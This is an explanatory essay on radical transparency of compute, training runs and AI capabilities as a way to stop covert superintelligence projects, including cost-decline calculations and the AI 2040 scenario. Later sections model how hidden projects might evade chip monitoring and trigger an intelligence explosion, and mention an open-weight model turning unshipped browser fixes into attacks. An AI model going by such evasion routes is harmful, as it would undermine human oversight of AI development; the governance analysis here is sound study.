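# Radical transparency of computing power and AI capabilities as a way to prevent dangerous AI

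## What would be made visible, to whom, and what is that meant to prevent?

Radical transparency means making AI hardware, training runs and capabilities visible well beyond the developer, and in its fullest form to everyone. Its supporters want to prevent someone from building a dangerous superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) before anyone else knows of the attempt. Only a few companies and states now have the resources to try. But as computing gets cheaper and methods improve, small actors (individuals or groups with far fewer resources than the leading AI companies or major states) may later be able to try too. Rules written for a few large firms would not cover them. Transparency might still constrain them if it made covert projects (AI development hidden from those entitled to know of it) too hard to conceal.

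A company that publishes safety tests alongside a new model practises a mild form of transparency. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued for a much stronger form in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He proposed a deal between the United States and China to slow AI down, with "total research transparency", meaning that nearly all frontier AI research would be published while model weights stayed secret. Most such proposals are aimed at large companies and rival states, and it is harder to say whether they would also catch a small actor.

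### Compute, training runs and models

Compute is the computing power used to develop or run AI. The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, it performs. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure stocks of hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip, that would provide the same computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest AI data centre by compute in late November 2026, holds about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

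A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. The result is a long list of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Running it is called inference. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, estimate that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, whereas training one takes tens of thousands. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point to the experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models that come before the run that produces a finished model. An observer who watches only for one enormous run would miss most of the research.

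Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and it rises as methods improve. These gains multiply with those from cheaper hardware. If the price of compute halves and a given capability needs half as much compute, that capability costs a quarter as much. Rising efficiency also makes any fixed legal threshold in FLOP less meaningful over time, because models trained with less compute than the threshold become more capable.

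### Three things to see and three audiences

A government could decide separately what to make visible and who gets to see it. Transparency might cover the hardware, the training runs performed on it, or the capabilities of the resulting models. The information might go to a regulator that keeps it confidential, to rival states, or to everyone. Each combination has at least one example, though several have not been put into practice.

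| | A regulator | Rival states | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | Reports on large computing clusters under US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | An international registry of AI chips (proposed) | Epoch AI's database of data centres |
| **Training runs** | Advance notice of very large runs under the same order (revoked) | US and Chinese auditors inside research data centres (proposed) | Audited figures on how companies use their compute (proposed) |
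| **Capabilities** | Reports on the risks of models that companies use internally | Auditors' reports that both governments approve (proposed) | The safety reports that companies publish with new models |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the US government of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and to share the results of their safety tests. Owners of large clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Before the order, Sastry and colleagues note, officials typically learned of a new model when the public did. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice have since introduced narrower duties. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney offers a common reporting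 standard for all three, covering the weeks in which companies run their most capable models internally before release.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency modelled on the IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities, and an agreement barring states without certified AI regulation from importing advanced chips. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, describes how US and Chinese auditors could monitor training runs and capabilities. The auditors would work inside a security boundary with the researchers and machines, and their reports could leave only after both sides had approved them.

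The public can already learn a lot about AI hardware. Epoch AI tracks 96 AI data centres through satellite images and building permits, which requires nobody's consent, and in November 2026 it published a report on a Huawei site in China. Less is disclosed when the public depends on developers' cooperation. EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and that OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1. It warns that a model able to help make biological weapons could reach the market without the public or politicians knowing.

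Two recent proposals would tighten this. The Frontier Act, a bill before the US Congress described in Hashim's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, would require all the developers it covers to release transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish, perhaps every two weeks, what share of their compute goes to serving customers, to making models more capable and to other uses, with an outside auditor checking the figures. The public could learn a good deal about known companies from either proposal. But someone building AI in secret would file nothing, so evidence of covert projects has to come from traces that outsiders can find for themselves.

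### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the argument that transparency could stop a small actor runs as follows.

1. A small actor could at some point build a superintelligence.
2. The attempt would leave traces.
3. Observers would notice those traces in time.
4. They could intervene, and they would.
5. The disclosure does not help dangerous builders more than it exposes them.

The conclusion depends on all five claims, and the sections below test each in turn. If the first is false, there may still be good reasons to watch companies and states, but there is no special reason to worry about lone builders.

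The first two premises are also in tension. As superintelligence becomes cheaper to build, more people could build it, but each attempt needs less hardware, electricity and money, and so leaves fewer traces. The argument therefore works best in a middle range, where a project is small enough for a group outside the big companies but still large enough to notice. That range may be wide or narrow, and it may not last. If projects became too small to notice, somebody would have to monitor people as well as machines, a prospect that the writer David Brin and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have each considered.

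The fifth premise is easy to forget because most discussions of transparency assume the information reaches the right people. A public list of data centres would do little to help someone build a dangerous AI, but a published training method might help them a great deal.

### Why advocates start from hardware

AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Sastry and colleagues argue for governing AI through compute by comparing the three. Data and algorithms are information, so they can spread very easily once published. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip is a physical object that can only be in one place, and while one person is using its full capacity, nobody else can use it.

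According to the paper, compute has four relevant properties. It is *detectable*, because large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips, a big building, cooling and a lot of power. It is *excludable*, because whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. It is *quantifiable*, because anyone with access can count the chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. And its *supply chain is concentrated*. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips when the paper appeared. A regulator who wants to know where new chips go can therefore start with the sales records of a few companies.

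The paper describes four ways to gain visibility. Governments could estimate each developer's capabilities from public information about its compute. They could require cloud providers and developers to report large training runs. They could keep an international registry of AI chips, or monitor what kind of work the chips do, using techniques that keep the content private. These are ordered roughly from least to most intrusive, and each provides information that the previous one doesn't. For example, a registry shows who owns a chip but little about how it is used, especially since most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies.

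Some of this has since become easier. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, the paper's example in 2024, would draw a little over 25 megawatts. The largest AI data centre by power that Epoch AI now lists draws 1,037 megawatts. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that inspectors could verify the amount, location and allocation of compute already or soon.

Hardware also comes first because almost any rule about training or safeguards fails if a developer can break it on hidden machines. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides verification into two tasks. The first is checking that the compute auditors can see does what its owner declares, and the second is checking that no other compute is hidden from them. The second task is large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI,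 Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so full access to all five would still leave most of the supply unexamined.

The framework offers less protection against small actors than its reputation suggests, and this limit is acknowledged in it. It recommends leaving small-scale computing out of governance, partly to protect privacy, on the expectation that dangerous uses of small amounts of compute will need other remedies. According to the framework, training across many sites or on lower-quality chips could also make projects harder to detect. Stolen or leaked weights are even harder to trace because a copy needs so little hardware to run. The case for monitoring hardware is strong for industrial-scale projects, but those projects are not the source of the worry about individuals.

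### Bohr's open world

The hope that openness could contain a dangerous technology is older than AI. On 9 June 1950 the physicist Niels Bohr, who had worked on the Allied atomic bomb project, published his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950). He appealed for an "open world", with free access to information about social conditions and technical enterprises in every country, including military preparations. The letter also quotes more precise proposals from memoranda he had put to American leaders in private since 1944. A memorandum from March 1945 calls for universal access to scientific discoveries and international control of every major technical enterprise, with a standing committee of experts to adjust the controls as the science advanced.

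Bohr's reasoning closely resembles the present argument. In a 1945 memorandum, he predicted that the bomb's materials would soon become simpler to produce, until any nation with great industrial resources could command enormous destructive power. An arms race prepared in secret would follow. But he argued that making those materials required such special efforts that inspectors with a right to look could find them. Bohr also expected openness itself to create trust between governments, a benefit not claimed for any chip registry. In 1948 he urged the United States to make the first offer. He thought even a refusal would help, because it would look like a confession of "lack of confidence in the strength of their own cause".

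Governments did not take up Bohr's proposal. Winston Churchill barely let him speak when they met in May 1944. Franklin Roosevelt received him warmly that August, but then agreed with Churchill to have him investigated for possible leaks to the Russians. According to Aaserud's *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, Churchill wrote that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". The Korean War began 16 days after the date of Bohr's open letter. Bohr went back to approaching statesmen privately, with little success.

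The arms race came, as Bohr had feared. But secrecy had not kept the project from Stalin. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), he started a Soviet programme in 1943 because of intelligence about the Allied one, and gave it top priority after Hiroshima. The Allies' secrecy had caused mistrust and achieved little surprise, but telling Stalin what he already knew might have changed nothing. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1964 that Bohr understood how out of character an open world would be for the Soviet Union.

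Better evidence for Bohr's view came in the late 1980s. At the Open World Conference (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel described how Soviet officials let American seismologists monitor the main nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. They also let visitors inspect a radar that violated an arms treaty, which helped lead to its dismantling. Another visit showed that a Soviet laser could not destroy satellites, although the US Department of Defense had claimed it could. Von Hippel concludes that Bohr was right about openness and trust. But the Soviet government chose which sites to open, and they were all far too big for a private group to own.

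At the same conference, the political scientist Ole Wæver applied Bohr's analysis to AI but did not assume that its conclusion carried over. Wæver argued that whether openness makes a technology safer has to be worked out field by field, because in some fields the dangers multiply when more people have the means. Someone who learned nuclear physics from open publications still needed uranium or plutonium to build a bomb, whereas a published AI method may reduce the compute that the next builder needs.

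## When could an individual afford the computing power for a dangerous AI?

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, warned in the Wired article *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could give individuals a destructive power once reserved for states. Building a nuclear weapon had required rare materials and protected information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large-scale work. Joy argued that the new technologies would need no large facilities, so accidents and abuses would for the first time be "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups". Their products might also copy themselves, which would let one mistake spread.

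Joy's argument about intelligent machines rested on a hardware forecast. He expected computing power to double every eighteen months, so that by 2030 manufacturers could mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought this would bring human-level computing power. He then moved almost directly from enough computing power to an intelligent robot, and wrote little about where the software would come from. AI also doesn't yet fit his description of a technology that needs no large facilities, since the leading models are built in some of the biggest data centres in the world. He may still be right about a later stage, when other people can reuse what those data centres produced.

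Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, jokingly proposed a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the IQ a person needs to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. The name refers to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The earliest traceable version of the joke is in Yudkowsky (2006), *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a draft book chapter dated 31 August. Yudkowsky considered faster hardware bad on balance because it lets people build AI with less understanding of how intelligence works, but doesn't help them make it safe.

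The same chapter considers a mild form of transparency, a law requiring researchers to report publicly how they keep their systems safe. Yudkowsky allowed that this might be enough if most researchers cooperate and no single defector can cause a global catastrophe. But he argued that whether a single defector can do so depends on the technology and isn't something people can choose.

A later forum post, *open problems in the law of mad science*, argues that the law is too vague to reason with. The law doesn't explain why the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world would drop by one point every eighteen months, or what those two numbers depend on. The post tentatively suggests that they depend mostly on economic growth. IQ is also an odd unit for a problem that may be mainly about money. For AI, at least, we can replace the IQ with a price and ask how fast that price is falling.

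Yudkowsky's later policy proposal depends on that rate. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, from 2023, calls for shutting down all large computing clusters and setting a ceiling on the compute anyone may use to train an AI, to be lowered over the years as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the ceiling started at 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order, and the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months. After ten years the ceiling would have to be about 3 × 10²¹ operations. A single H100 chip, which performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, could reach that total in five weeks. Any treaty with a compute threshold faces this difficulty, because a rule that at first covers only a handful of giant clusters would eventually have to cover individual chips.

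### How fast the price is falling

Training a model to a given level gets cheaper as chips and methods improve. To measure the gain from methods, researchers fix a level of performance and look for the smallest training run that reached it at successive dates. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites two such estimates, both now out of date. The earlier one, from image recognition, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark program of 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. For language models, Ho and others estimated a faster rate, with the compute needed halving every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 13 months).

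*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three more recent estimates. Epoch AI puts the halving time at about 8 months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which is a halving every 6 months. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) puts the improvement at threefold a year, which is a halving about every 7½ months.

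The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch's figure, which is close to the older 8.4 months, concerns the compute used in training. Amodei's is an informed guess. Gundlach and colleagues measured what customers pay to run models on benchmarks, and found that the price of a given score had been falling five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. To control for competition between sellers and for better hardware, which each explained part of that fall, they looked only at open models and divided out the decline in hardware prices. The remaining improvement, threefold a year, mostly concerns running models, so the rate may differ for someone training one from scratch.

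Measuring any of this over a long period is hard because most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, after which they no longer separate good models from better ones, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The paper offers a statistical method for putting models evaluated on different tests on one scale. Estimates also depend heavily on what is measured. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* proposes a rate twenty times the estimate from Gundlach and colleagues for catch-up progress, meaning the falling cost of reaching a level that somebody else has already reached. A small actor would care about this rate most.

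Chips improve more slowly. Compute per dollar is commonly assumed to double every 2.5 years, based on older data for graphics processors. That figure may be out of date, but it has a limited effect on the answer, as the next calculation shows.

### From a billion dollars to ten thousand

Let K be what a training run costs today and B the budget of the person who wants to do it. Better methods halve the cost every h₁ years and cheaper chips halve it every h₂ years. After t years the run costs

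K × 2^(−t/h₁) × 2^(−t/h₂).

Setting this equal to B and solving for t gives the waiting time:

t = log₂(K/B) ÷ (1/h₁ + 1/h₂).

The numerator is the number of times the cost must halve, and the denominator is the number of halvings per year. Going from $1 billion to $10,000 takes 16.6 halvings. If h₁ is 8 months and h₂ is 2.5 years, better methods provide 1.5 halvings a year and better chips provide 0.4, for a total of 1.9. The wait is then 16.6 divided by 1.9, or about 8.7 years.

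| Assumption | Efficiency halves the cost every | Chips halve the cost every | Years from $1 billion to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's rate | 8 months | 2.5 years | 8.7 |
| Rate from Gundlach and colleagues | 7.6 months | 2.5 years | 8.4 |
| Amodei's guess | 6 months | 2.5 years | 6.9 |
| Slow end of the older range | 13 months | 2.5 years | 12.6 |
| Sixtyfold a year | 2 months | 2.5 years | 2.6 |
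| Chips stop getting cheaper | 8 months | never | 11.1 |
| Methods stop improving | never | 2.5 years | 41.5 |

At the three recent rates, the wait would be seven to nine years. Almost all the uncertainty is about how fast methods will improve. The wait in the first row would change only slightly with the growth of compute per dollar, to 8.3 years if it doubled every two years or 9.5 if it doubled every four. Without any improvement in methods, the wait would be more than four decades. Anyone who wanted to keep this capability from individuals would achieve far more by slowing the spread of better methods than by making chips more expensive, if either were possible.

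Kembery quotes an older estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years. This is a rough check on the first row of the table, which implies a fall of about 720-fold. Kembery calculated that by 2029, training a model equal to the best of 2024 might cost as much as a family car.

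Trends like these could slow down or speed up. Kembery warns that progress may reach unknown limits, but also describes a "slipstream effect", in which frontier models help to automate AI research and so reduce the compute that later builders need. Either way, a small actor may gain less than average, because some methods help only in very large training runs and companies can keep others secret.

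### Running a model is much cheaper than making one

The calculation so far assumes that a person trains a model from scratch. Most people who use powerful AI at home will never do that, because someone else has already paid for the training.

Training a language model costs far more than running it, mainly because training processes far more text. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a standard design, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so running the model takes about two operations per weight per token. Training takes about six, three times as many, because it also involves calculating how every weight should change after each prediction. Training goes through trillions of tokens, while a long answer may have a thousand.

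Training a model with 30 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 2.7 × 10²⁴. One H100 chip working at 40% of its peak speed would need about 200 years. Writing a 1,000-token answer with the finished model takes 6 × 10¹³ operations. The same chip could do that arithmetic in a fraction of a second, although moving the weights through memory makes it slower in practice. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new material. For 10 million tokens of new text, the chip could do the arithmetic in a little over an hour. Techniques that adjust only a small part of the weights reduce the memory required.

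Fine-tuning can improve a model a lot for little money. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B, a model released by Alibaba, on 1,000 worked examples. In Epoch AI's data, the original scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the fine-tuned version, s1-32B, scored 59.6%. This was cheap because Alibaba had already trained the original.

### What fits on one graphics card

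Epoch AI has also measured how long frontier performance takes to reach home computers. It compared the best models at each date with the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) that fit on one high-end gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, then priced under $2,500. In data up to August 2025, the models that fit on one card performed as well as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024, and LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% in July 2025.

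Some of the gain comes from getting the same ability out of fewer weights. GPT-4, with an estimated 1.8 trillion weights, had a rating of 1,275 in June 2023 on LMArena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A year later, Google's Gemma 2 reached 1,286 with 27 billion weights. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so small models may take somewhat longer to catch up in real use.

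The lag is even shorter if the model doesn't have to run on a single gaming card. Epoch AI (2026) finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6 to 7 months for hacking and other cyber skills. The larger of these models need far more hardware than a gaming card, but an individual can rent that hardware.

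An individual can already afford some dangerous AI abilities. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Running costs are also falling. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

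If the lag held for a superintelligence, people could run something comparable at home within about a year, though it might take nine years before an individual could train it. Someone would first have to release or steal the weights, and then someone would have to make a smaller version. Developers might well stop releasing weights before then. The lag depends on decisions by a few companies as much as on technology, so it is unsafe to assume it will stay the same.

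A dangerous task could still be expensive even if the price per token is low, because recent "reasoning" models can use a lot of compute working through a single question before they answer. In the discussion of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, one participant notes that training compute has therefore become a worse guide to total cost. The same participant adds that the tasks models do today cost very little in absolute terms. If one of those tasks were catastrophic, a tenfold increase in its cost would hardly matter.

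### The argument from the brain

Some also argue that a desktop machine might be enough for human-level intelligence, because a brain runs on about 20 watts. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the processing power and memory needed to match the brain's general intellectual performance. By extending past trends in computing, he predicted that cheap machines would have that much in the 2020s.

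Joseph Carlsmith made a more cautious estimate in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10%. One H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

Estimates are much larger for copying a brain than for matching its abilities. *Slowing Moore's Law* gives a range from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ operations a second for emulating a whole brain. According to the essay, an AI designed from scratch might need as much computing power if it were as inefficient as an emulated brain, or far less if there are efficient methods that evolution couldn't use.

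Even the most favourable of these figures covers only the computation needed to run a mind, not the computation needed to produce one. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain working at 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform roughly 10²⁴ operations while growing to adulthood. About a thousand H100s could do the same number in a month. Most individuals could not afford this, but a small company could. The 10²⁴ operations are a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's order.

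But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to shape the structure of a newborn's brain, and the calculation leaves out that search. It also leaves out how to write the software. The models that now run on gaming cards were trained on far larger machines, so they don't show that anyone could have created them on a card. And matching one human brain is well short of superintelligence. The brain makes it plausible that the minimum hardware is small, but it doesn't help predict when somebody will find a method that gets close to the minimum.

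### Nobody knows the starting cost

The $1 billion in the worked example was only an illustration. Nobody has published a measured cost of building a superintelligence, and the cost of existing models doesn't show how much more would be needed. At the rates in the first row of the table, each tenfold increase in K adds 1.75 years to the wait, so the $10,000 version arrives after about 12 years if K is $100 billion and nearly 16 if it is $10 trillion. Denain and Wu found that most research compute goes on work other than the final training run, which suggests that a pioneer would pay for many failed experiments that a follower with the recipe could skip.

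Present methods might not produce a superintelligence at any price. K would then have no finite value until somebody found a better method, and might be quite low afterwards. A formula that assumes steady halvings cannot predict that kind of jump, and a lone builder would have the best chance of surprising everyone in that case.

If the decline is steady, though, the time between the day when $1 billion is enough and the day when $10,000 is enough doesn't depend on K. At the same rates, it is 8.7 years. A group with $1 million could afford the training about 5.2 years after developers with $1 billion. The richest developers would therefore have the technology for several years before an individual could train it. At sixtyfold a year, they would have it for about two years and seven months.

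## Could a small group overtake the largest developers?

If the largest developers were several years ahead, governments would have time to learn what a new capability does and who else is close to having it. But that lead would disappear if a small group found a method good enough to catch up without much compute. Whether that could happen depends on how much of AI progress comes from compute and how much from ideas, which researchers disagree about sharply.

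### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of falling costs. The *access effect* lets more people reach a given level of performance, because reaching it costs less every year. For example, training a program to classify 93% of the images in a standard test correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* lets each developer get more performance from the same budget, and the biggest spenders benefit as much as anyone.

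Their model divides developers into large investors who build the most advanced AI, secondary companies with smaller budgets, and individuals or academics with very little compute. It assumes that each group spends a constant amount, gains equally from better chips and methods, and uses only AI models it trained itself. Suppose a large investor spends $1 billion on a training run and a small company spends $1 million. Once efficiency has improved a thousandfold, the company can train what the investor trained at the start. But the investor's $1 billion now achieves what $1 trillion would have achieved at the start, so the investor still has a thousand times as much effective compute as the company. Large investors therefore reach each new capability first, and the other groups follow in order of budget.

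This applies to dangerous capabilities as well as useful ones. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large developers' decisions deserve particular scrutiny, and that the time between when a dangerous capability is discovered and when it spreads to malicious people is critical for preparing defences. So even people who worry mainly about individuals have a reason to want transparency from large companies, because those companies' models show what individuals may be able to build later.

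Even if the largest developers keep their lead, a small group could do serious harm once its own models are capable enough. The leaders could use their better models for defence, for instance to detect cyberattacks, but in some fields the attacker has the advantage. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker model. Developers may also fail to notice a model's dangerous capability until after they have released it.

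The lead could also shrink if performance reaches a ceiling, because extra compute would stop helping the leaders while everyone else continued to catch up. Others could also catch up if the largest companies decided that models above a certain strength were uncontrollable and refused to build them. Training costs would continue to fall, and eventually someone less careful could afford to build one. A treaty that limits only the largest developers would leave the same opening for others.

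In practice, the gap can be wider or narrower than the model predicts. Large investors widen it by increasing their spending over time and keeping some of their methods secret, while released model weights close it at once. A few dangerous tools also never needed much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used in the same year for its language model GPT-3. One H100 chip working at 40% of its peak speed could do that in three days. AlphaFold is not a weapon, but Pilz and colleagues warn that similar design tools could help people make biological weapons.

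### Do better methods help small builders as much?

Better methods may not benefit everyone equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The paper covers the compute needed to train models, whereas *The Price of Progress* covers the price of running them. Their analysis starts from an estimate by Ho and others that the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

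To find out which inventions had produced that gain, the researchers removed the improvements in a small modern language model one at a time (a method called ablation) and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the changes had reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together with the switch to the modern architecture, the tested changes reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the individual reductions. Published estimates for other improvements, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

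The researchers suspected that some inventions save more at larger scales. They compared the transformer, the architecture behind present language models, with the older LSTM (long short-term memory network), training both at sizes from 1.6 million weights to between 20 and 30 million. A model's error, measured above a floor that no amount of training removes, falls roughly as a power of the compute C:

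error = a × C^(−α).

If two methods have the same exponent α, the better one saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. But if the old method has exponent α₁ and the new one a larger exponent α₂, the saving is proportional to

C^(1 − α₁/α₂),

where C is the compute the old method would have needed. The saving therefore grows with the size of the project.

In the experiments, transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach a fairly easy error level and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023, and found that the change of architecture cut the compute needed 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, which DeepMind introduced with its Chinchilla model, cut it another 3.7-fold, and all the other improvements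 they counted cut it 2.6-fold. The total reduction was about 3,360-fold. The new architecture and the Chinchilla rule, whose benefits depend on scale, accounted for 88% of it, measured in logarithms. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ operations, the total reduction could be as little as 20-fold, which is smaller than the gain Moore's law would bring in ten years.

They conclude that better methods have helped developers with large budgets far more than those with small ones. But an individual who can rent a single H100 for a year now has enough computing power to get the full benefit of the methods of 2023, since the chip performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations in that time at 40% of its peak. That person would be at a disadvantage if newer methods only helped in runs thousands of times larger.

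The result also affects how long an individual would have to wait to afford a capability. Excluding the change of architecture, the improvements Gundlach and colleagues counted made training about ten times more efficient. If they had arrived evenly between 2017 and 2023, the compute needed for a given result would have halved every 22 months, compared with every 8 months in Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate, with chips improving as before, the cost of a training run would take about 17½ years to fall from $1 billion to $10,000, about twice as long as at Epoch AI's rate. Adding a threefold gain from better data would shorten this to about 14 years. Another change as large as the transformer could shorten the wait abruptly, but nobody can plan when one will be discovered.

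These figures are uncertain because they are extrapolated from very small models across many factors of ten. If the difference between the exponents is a quarter larger or smaller than measured, the two large changes still account for most of the gain, but the exact multiples are sensitive to that difference. The experiments also don't cover methods invented since 2023, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, and some of those may behave differently.

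### How far behind a hidden project would fall

The AI Futures Project makes a related argument about governments, which are much stronger opponents than a lone builder. Under the US–Chinese deal in its scenario *AI 2040*, each government has to consider that the other might be running a covert project on hidden chips. The danger is that such a project could start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. The AI Futures Project argues that this would happen very slowly with so few chips.

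Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, summarises the estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments could trace about 98.5% of existing chips. If one of them hid the remaining 1.5% and used it to develop military AI, it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage.

The central number is how much a shortage of compute slows research. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of open questions published the day after the scenario, estimates that with a tenth of the compute an intelligence explosion would go six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same ratio held for each further tenfold cut, the delays would multiply like this:

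| Share of the compute | Times slower, low end | Times slower, central estimate | Times slower, high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 3.5 | 6 | 8 |
| One hundredth | 12 | 36 | 64 |
| One thousandth | 43 | 216 | 512 |

An intelligence explosion that would take 4 months with all of the compute would take 12 years with a hundredth of it. The interval around that estimate runs from 4 to 21 years, and whether a treaty has time to work could depend on where in that range the true figure falls.

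In the discussion below the list, a reader quoted the scenario's supplement on covert projects, which says a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The reader objected that running a human brain takes perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a project of that size could raise an artificial mind at a hundred times human speed, giving it 25 years of experience in three months.

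The AI Futures Project replied that methods spread to covert projects but compute doesn't, so the scenario deliberately gets most of its progress from more compute. It added that the 1.5 million figure doesn't account for the chance of detection. The reader then asked what would prevent the hidden project from rediscovering the methods that everyone else had agreed to avoid. This is the weak point in the argument, because the slowdown estimate assumes that research relies on a lot of compute and wouldn't apply to a project that found a way around that.

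Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* uses the same estimate, which it gives as about fivefold, to argue against the plan. In the scenario, total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 while the treaty holds back software. If the treaty then collapsed, an intelligence explosion would go about 25 times faster than without the delay. A state that broke the agreement could also start using the published but forbidden algorithms almost immediately.

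An ordinary small group would be slowed far more. A group with 1,000 H100-equivalents has 1,500 times less compute than the median hidden state project. By the central estimate, it would be another 300 times slower, though the ratio may not hold across so large a gap. Such a group could not expect to overtake the big companies by doing the same research on fewer chips.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander acknowledges that the protection is temporary. Chips and methods will keep improving, and he says that once people can train a dangerous AI on academic-grade hardware, agreements of this kind become impossible, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. The scenario's plan is to finish the work before then.

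### A brain in a box in a basement

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain for clues about AI safety, thinks that large language models will never become superintelligent, however much compute developers give them. He expects someone to discover a different kind of learning method that will produce superintelligence with very little compute. The AI Futures Project's estimate does not account for such a discovery.

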